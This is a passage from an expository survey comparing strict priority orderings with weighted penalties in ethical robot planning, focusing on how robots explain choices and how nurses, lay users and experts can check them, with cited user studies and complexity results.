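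Inclusion comparison doesn't have this problem, but it can leave plans incomparable, and then the claim that some value always decides is false. If somebody asks the robot why it chose the horn over the detour through the ward, it can truthfully say only that its values allowed either. A robot that uses weighted penalties can nearly always cite a difference between the totals, though a difference of 12 to 11 may reflect only a rough guess at one of the weights.

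A question that names no alternative, such as "why did you ask?", is also harder to answer with the strict ordering. Near the theatre, asking is better than sounding the horn because of level 1 and better than staying put because of level 3. The answer therefore needs two reasons, and may need more if there are more alternatives. Winikoff's program handles such questions by finding the possible alternatives and combining the explanations for all of them. The weighted robot can give one number for each plan, 1 for asking, 2 for staying put and 9 for the horn, but these numbers don't show which values were involved.

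Neither a ranking nor a weight of 3 explains why annoyance matters more than lateness. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) argues that users find it much easier to put objectives in order than to give them exact weights. But only two of the four objectives in that work had a fairly natural order, so the experiments used two different orders. A designer whose objectives have no natural order can't give a convincing reason for the order chosen, even if every explanation based on it is short.

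The explanation also gets longer if the order changes with the situation. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) describes agents with a separate ordering for each context and an ordering of the contexts themselves. The hospital robot similarly has different settings for routine and urgent deliveries. On a routine delivery it asks because the horn would annoy people, and on an urgent one it sounds the horn because asking would cause a delay. Level 2 decides both times. Someone who heard both explanations would think the robot inconsistent unless it also mentioned that the second delivery was urgent.

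Two orderings can also lead to the same choice for different reasons. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for self-driving cars, uses the term "key rule" for the rule that determines which of two drives is better, and counts how often a change to the ranking changes the key rule. Near the theatre, the hospital robot chooses to ask under either ordering of danger and annoyance, but the reason is danger in one case and annoyance in the other. A designer who accidentally swapped the two could not see the mistake in the choice but could see it in the explanation. The weighted explanation is just as useful for this, since a list with a penalty of 1 for a danger and 3 for an annoyance also looks wrong.

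### Programs that explain their choices

The shopping robot of Kasenberg and colleagues is an early program that explains choices between ranked rules in ordinary English. When somebody asks why something happened, the program looks for a course of action in which it wouldn't have happened. There are four possible results:

- The question is mistaken, because the thing didn't happen.
- No alternative was possible.
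- An alternative was possible and would have been equally good.
- An alternative was possible but would have been worse.

The user can then ask what the robot would have done instead, which rules it would have broken, and why that would have been worse. To answer the last question, the program lists as few of the alternative's violations as it needs to exceed the penalty for what the robot actually did. When the user asks why the robot didn't leave with both the glasses and the watch, the final answer is that taking the glasses without paying is worse than leaving without the watch.

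This answer is easy to follow, but the user can't tell from it whether the rule against theft has strict priority or just a larger weight, because one theft is worse than one missing item in both cases. To find out, the user would have to ask whether the robot would steal one item to avoid leaving without fifty others. The robot also describes its shopping rule as a duty to leave with everything, although the rule adds a penalty for each missing item. Kasenberg and colleagues chose the simpler wording to keep the sentences short.

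*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, by Liao, Anderson and Anderson, describes a robot that looks after an elderly person and uses neither fixed weights nor a fixed ranking. In one situation, the patient has refused medication. The robot warns the patient that it will notify an overseer, instead of going to charge its battery. Four of its seven duties are relevant to this comparison, and the numbers show how far each action satisfies or violates them:

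| Duty | Warn the patient | Charge the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize harm | 1 | −1 |
| Do good to the patient | −1 | −1 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 0 |
| Stay ready for work | 0 | 1 |

The robot compares actions using ten clauses that a program derived from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions. The clause that applies here requires the better action to score at least one point higher on avoiding harm and no lower on preventing long periods of patient immobility. It also limits how much worse the action may score on two other duties and sets no effective limit for the remaining three.

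The explanation for not charging is that preventing harm, even with some loss of autonomy, matters more than staying ready. It leaves out the duty to do good because both actions violate that duty equally. It also omits that charging would violate the duty to minimize harm, so it understates the case for the warning. The robot can name a single clause, just as it can name a single deciding level, but checking the clause means checking up to seven thresholds. Liao, Anderson and Anderson suggest that future work could link each clause to the cases behind it. The robot could then justify the rule by citing an ethicist's judgement, which a bare ranking doesn't allow.

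Baum and colleagues want explanations to be a by-product of the decision. Their care robot would store a graph of the arguments it considered, with the strength of each, so that people could look up its reasons later. They leave open how to turn the graph into an explanation. If the graph covered many possible situations and principles, somebody would have to choose which arguments to mention.

Among recent programs, Drechsler and Plump's comes closest to the deciding-level procedure. When an attacker asks where somebody is, the output lists the properties each action violates, gives 100 as the highest priority on which the actions differ, and names the better action. But that priority is not always the reason for the choice. When the program rejects saving a life by discriminating, the highest priority on which the actions differ is again 100, which favors saving the life. A correct explanation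 would have to name the hard constraint against discrimination instead.

*Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) describes a method that doesn't depend on either rule. The robot stores the properties of two plans, works out which is better, and tells a person how they differ. In tests, the method was better than an earlier one at leaving out what the plans had in common, and its explanations would take the robot less time to deliver. *TREX* (2026) still finds a gap in methods for explaining agents that learn to pursue several objectives at once. It proposes explanations based on an agent's trajectories, the sequences of states and actions it goes through.

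None of these methods helps if the robot has misjudged the situation. Drechsler and Plump warn that their program depends on another component to decide, for example, whether a piece of advice counts as manipulation. If the hospital robot wrongly places itself near the operating theatre, it will explain that it asked because the horn is dangerous there. That explanation correctly reports how the robot compared the plans, but it repeats the mistake about location, as would a weighted list of penalties.

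## Can people without technical training check the robot's choices?

A nurse who works alongside the hospital robot may want to know whether its rule is a good one, what it will do in a situation she expects, and whether it made the right choice this morning. These are three kinds of lay verification, and what she has to do for each depends on the rule:

| Task | Strict priority ordering | Weighted penalty sum |
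|---|---|---|
| Judge the rule | Decide whether one violation on a level really is worse than any combination of violations below it | Decide whether the weights are right, singly and in combination |
| Predict a choice | List the robot's options and what each violates, then read down the levels until the options differ | Make the same list, then add up the weights |
| Audit a past choice | Check the facts about each value down to the deciding level | Check the facts about every value on which the plans differ |

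Grandi and colleagues suggest that the simplicity of their model could help the public accept ethical robots, but neither version of their paper reports a test with people. They say the most important next step is to try the model in simple robotics scenarios, which wouldn't test this claim either. Acceptance also wouldn't show that people can check the robot's choices, because a patient may accept a robot whose rule sounds sensible without being able to tell whether the robot follows it.

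### Judging the rule

A ranked list is easier to read correctly than a list of weights. The hospital robot's weights are 6 for a danger and 3 for an annoyance. When outcomes are certain and each value can be violated only once, these weights put plans in exactly the same order as a list that ranks danger strictly first. But someone reading the weights could think the robot treats a danger as only twice as bad as an annoyance, a judgment most nurses would reject.

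It is also hard to see the consequences of a set of weights by looking at each weight separately. When two plans are compared, each value can count against the first plan, against the second, or against neither. With four values, there are 25 ways to set one group of violations against another, and with ten values there are 28,501. The weights determine the result in every case, but the nurse has to add up the weights in each group to find it. If every value has its own priority level, she only has to see which group contains the highest-ranked violated value.

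But it is easy to approve a ranking too quickly. Nearly everyone would put "hurt nobody" above "wake nobody" until somebody mentions one bruise and two hundred sleeping patients. A better test is to ask, for each level above the lowest, whether one violation there is worse than violating everything below it. For the hospital robot's routine list, this takes two questions:

1. Is doing something dangerous worse than annoying people and never delivering the blood?
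2. Is annoying people worse than never delivering the blood?

A nurse who answers yes to both questions, and agrees that violations common to both plans cancel out, has approved every comparison the list can produce. Many nurses would probably answer no to the second question. If the person in the corridor is wearing headphones and doesn't hear the robot ask them to move, the list keeps the robot waiting there with the blood. The list looks harmless because asking usually works.

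The nurse reads the values in English, while the robot follows formulas, and she can't check whether the two match. Even experts make mistakes in such formulas. The workshop version of Grandi and colleagues' paper defines a plan as at least as good as another if, on some level, it satisfies everything the other satisfies, and the two tie on all higher levels. Any two plans that satisfy the same values on level 1 would therefore count as equally good, and the lower levels would never break the tie. Far from the operating theatre, for example, the robot could either sound its horn or ask. The full version of the paper has the correct definition, which requires at least one additional value on the deciding level. The mistake is in a single symbol, and nobody could find it by reading the list of values.

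In *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*, Menon, Carta and colleagues looked at how to involve people in judging such trade-offs before a robot is built. They ran a pilot workshop at the University of Hertfordshire in which teams invented situations where a home robot's principles conflict. For example, when a user asks for an alcoholic drink, the robot should both obey the user and protect their health. Each team had a block with sliding bars and could move each bar towards one of two competing principles.

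Participants rated their own understanding of ethical priorities in robots from 0 to 5, before and after the workshop. The average rose from 2.6 to 3.8 among those without a background in robotics, and from 3.4 to 4.2 among those with one. Fewer than 20 people took part, and Menon and colleagues claim no statistical significance. The group was also far from typical of the public, since 93% had a background in design and 43% in robotics.

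The workshop didn't test whether people could check a robot's decision about a trade-off, and people can feel that they understand a trade-off without being able to do this. The teams used the bars for 45% of the first phase, when they were inventing situations, but hardly used them in the second phase, when they had to agree on how the robot should behave, so the bars seem to have helped people talk about conflicts more than settle them.

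Another group of fewer than 20 people, none with a background in robotics or design, used a digital version of the bars. They watched five short films of a robot in a house and set the bars for each. Half had to guess how the tool worked at first, but 80% found it very or somewhat easy to use. This suggests that people without training can express a trade-off between principles, which is closer to setting a weight than to ranking. It doesn't show whether their settings would produce the behaviour they wanted. In one film, the robot publicly warns a woman about her medication, and she asks it to go on managing her health. The conflict involves four principles, including privacy and obedience, so a bar that pairs two of them covers only part of it.

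### Predicting what the robot will do

To predict the robot's choice, the nurse has to know its options, what each would violate, and how the robot compares them. A strict ordering makes only the comparison easier. This helps little in the corridor but more with the night delivery, where a nurse who adds up the weights will predict the wrong route if she forgets that going through the hall would hold up the staff lift.

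Someone checking the robot's choices needs to know more than the ranked list. The goals move up a level on an urgent delivery, so she has to know whether the delivery is urgent. She may also overlook an option, such as squeezing silently past the person in its way. Robots with the same list can behave differently when other people's actions affect the outcome, because Grandi and colleagues allow a robot to compare plans by either their best cases or their worst.

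Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, tested prediction directly. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after removing those who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Participants first read the trolley problem, in which a man can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. They then read a robot's verdict on it, with a reason based on one of three principles:

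- **Deontology:** an action is permissible if it is not bad in itself.
- **Utilitarianism:** the outcome must be the best one available.
- **Do no harm:** the action must not cause anything bad.

Three of the six groups read only a verdict on pulling the lever. The other three read a contrastive explanation, which also gave a verdict on not pulling it. Everyone then read about a man on a bridge who can stop the trolley only by pushing somebody in front of it, and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts.

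Participants thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing if they had read the utilitarian reason than if they had read either of the others. Krarup and colleagues conclude that participants worked out how the robot reasons and applied it to the new case, instead of reporting their own moral views. This is good evidence that a sentence or two of explanation can change what people expect of a robot. It is weaker evidence that the explanation makes those expectations more accurate, because the analysis compares average ratings between groups, and no group made predictions without an explanation.

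The contrastive explanations did not do significantly better than the others, though two differences came close to the usual 0.05 threshold, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.065. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may supply the missing contrast themselves. Grandi and colleagues' argument for the strict ordering relies on contrastive questions, so if people already infer why the other option was worse, a robot that can state the reason in one line may not help them predict its choices much better.

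The experiment didn't compare ranks with weights. The utilitarian principle does involve adding up numbers, but participants read only that saving five lives is better than saving one, so they never had to weigh one kind of harm against another. The deontological groups read that pulling a lever is not bad in itself, and they had to guess that the robot would judge pushing a man differently. Someone who knows a robot's ranking also has to guess whenever she can't tell what the robot counts as "dangerous".

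Research on interpretable machine learning gives some indirect evidence. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) compared two formats for rules that classify cases. In a decision list, the first rule that applies determines the answer, so a reader can use the fifth rule only after checking that the first four don't apply. In a decision set, a reader can understand each rule on its own. People answered questions about decision sets faster and more accurately, so an ordered format is not necessarily the easiest to follow. The parallel with a robot's values is loose, though, because a priority ranking orders values by importance, while the order of a decision list determines which rule applies.

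In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues showed people a program that estimated the prices of flats with a weighted sum. People predicted its estimates best when it used only two factors and displayed the weights. But people who saw the weights were worse at noticing badly wrong estimates, apparently because they had too much information to take in. If these results carry over to robots, showing a nurse a short weighted sum might help her predict the robot's choices but make its mistakes harder to notice.

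Neither of these experiments involved robots or ethics, and neither compared a strict ordering of values with weights for the same values. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) studied a planner that trades off several objectives, which is closer to the weighted robot. They argue that users who can't follow the trade-offs may not know whether the planner is making the right decisions. They developed contrastive explanations of the trade-offs in everyday terms and tested them in an experiment with people. Since researchers have also worked on explaining weighted rules, it would be unfair to compare a well-explained ranking with an unexplained total.

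### Auditing one choice

Suppose the robot asked someone to move this morning, and the surgeon thinks it should have used the horn. Checking its choice against that one alternative is easy. Grandi and colleagues prove that comparing two given plans is in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Even a complicated value is quick to check, because a program can evaluate the smallest parts of its formula first and build up to the whole. The weighted rule changes only the last step, where the program adds up penalties instead of comparing the plans level by level. For short plans and a handful of values, a patient person could apply either rule on paper.

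It is much harder to show that the robot chose the best plan of all. Grandi and colleagues show that deciding whether a better plan exists, up to a given length, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, with no limit on time. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, in that a fast method for any one of them would provide a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

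A simple search for a better plan needs little memory but can take a very long time. The program generates every possible plan in turn, compares it with the robot's plan, and then discards it, so it never stores more than two plans. But the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With four possible actions (ask, sound the horn, move, do nothing), there are about a million plans of ten steps. A computer that checks a million plans per second would need about a second for these, 13 days for plans of twenty steps, and over 36,000 years for plans of thirty. Practical planners skip most of these plans, and many real problems are easy, but no known shortcut works every time.

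This difficulty arises even when the robot has only one value and there is nothing to rank. Grandi and colleagues prove this by starting from a known hard problem, whether a robot can reach a goal within a certain number of actions. They make that goal the robot's only value and take a plan that misses it. A better plan then exists exactly when the goal is reachable. The same argument applies to weighted penalties if the value has a weight of 1, so finding out whether some plan has a lower total is at least as hard as finding out whether the goal is reachable. A strict ordering makes it easier to say why one plan beats another, but not to prove that no other plan beats both.

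People without technical training can still show that the robot chose badly. The surgeon needs only one better plan, such as going round by the east lift, and a program can quickly confirm that it is better. If she can't think of one, that is only weak evidence that the robot chose well, so a lay audit can't certify its choice.

A robot's excuses are similarly hard to confirm. A robot that delivered the blood late may explain that every available plan violated at least one value. Grandi and colleagues show that deciding whether a situation is a moral conflict of this kind is also PSPACE-complete. The surgeon can refute the excuse by finding a plan that satisfies every value, but she can't easily confirm it. Grandi and colleagues add that practical robots may often be unable to guarantee a non-dominated plan, and they want methods that at least come close to one. A nurse who applies the ranking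 perfectly may therefore predict a better plan than the one such a robot carries out.

An audit also depends on facts that the rule doesn't supply. Grandi and colleagues assume that the environment is known and that actions have certain effects, but neither is true in a real corridor. If the robot wrongly records that it is far from the operating theatre, sounding the horn on an urgent delivery will pass an audit under either rule. A nurse may be better than an engineer at catching this error, because she knows where the theatre is. She is less able to check the robot's forecasts. When the robot rejects the horn because it expects the noise to be dangerous, nobody can find out afterwards whether it would have been.

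### What experts can check instead

Model checking covers far more situations than any lay audit, including runs of a program that have never happened. In their 2016 article on ethical choices, Dennis and colleagues used it to verify that a program picks the most ethical plan available according to its beliefs. The proof does not establish whether those beliefs are true, so a robot that is mistaken about its location can sound the horn outside the theatre and still behave exactly as proved.

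Experts and lay people are therefore good at different parts of the check. An expert can prove that the robot follows its list of priorities, but has no special authority on whether the list is right, and usually isn't present when the robot misjudges where it is. A hospital could have experts verify the program, and then ask staff and patients to judge the list and report situations the robot got wrong.

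This arrangement doesn't require the robot to use a strict ordering internally. If its weights are priority-preserving, an expert can confirm this and give the nurse the equivalent ranked list to judge. As long as outcomes are certain, the list describes the robot's choices exactly. No such list exists for a robot whose lesser values are meant to add up to outweigh a higher one. The nurse then has to judge either the exchange rates between values or a set of worked cases that someone has chosen well enough to cover the totals that would surprise her.

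Tools that let people write a robot's rules still require expert knowledge at some point. *Principles2Plan*, the prototype from December 2025 in which a language model drafts ethical rules, has four pages. The second, written for ordinary readers, lists the rules in English with the language model's reasons and lets the user rate the importance of each ethical feature, such as dishonesty, from 1 to 5. But the first page requires a planning problem written in PDDL, and the user reviews code on the third.

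The developers assume that users understand basic planning and know PDDL and its extension for ethical rules. They admit that the tool's intended users, who include experts in fields where robots raise ethical questions, are unlikely to know either. Skipping the code page would be risky because code generation succeeded only 82.2% of the time in an earlier evaluation of the method with one language model. The tool also converts the ratings from 1 to 5 into action costs, and this conversion, rather than anything the user enters, determines whether one feature rated 5 outweighs any number of features rated 4.

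The last page of *Principles2Plan* is easier to use. It shows the plan that follows the ethical rules next to the plan the same planner produces without them. A care worker who can't read the code could see, for example, that the rules make the robot knock before entering. But the page compares plans for only one problem at a time, and a mistake in the code may not affect the plan until the robot faces a different problem.
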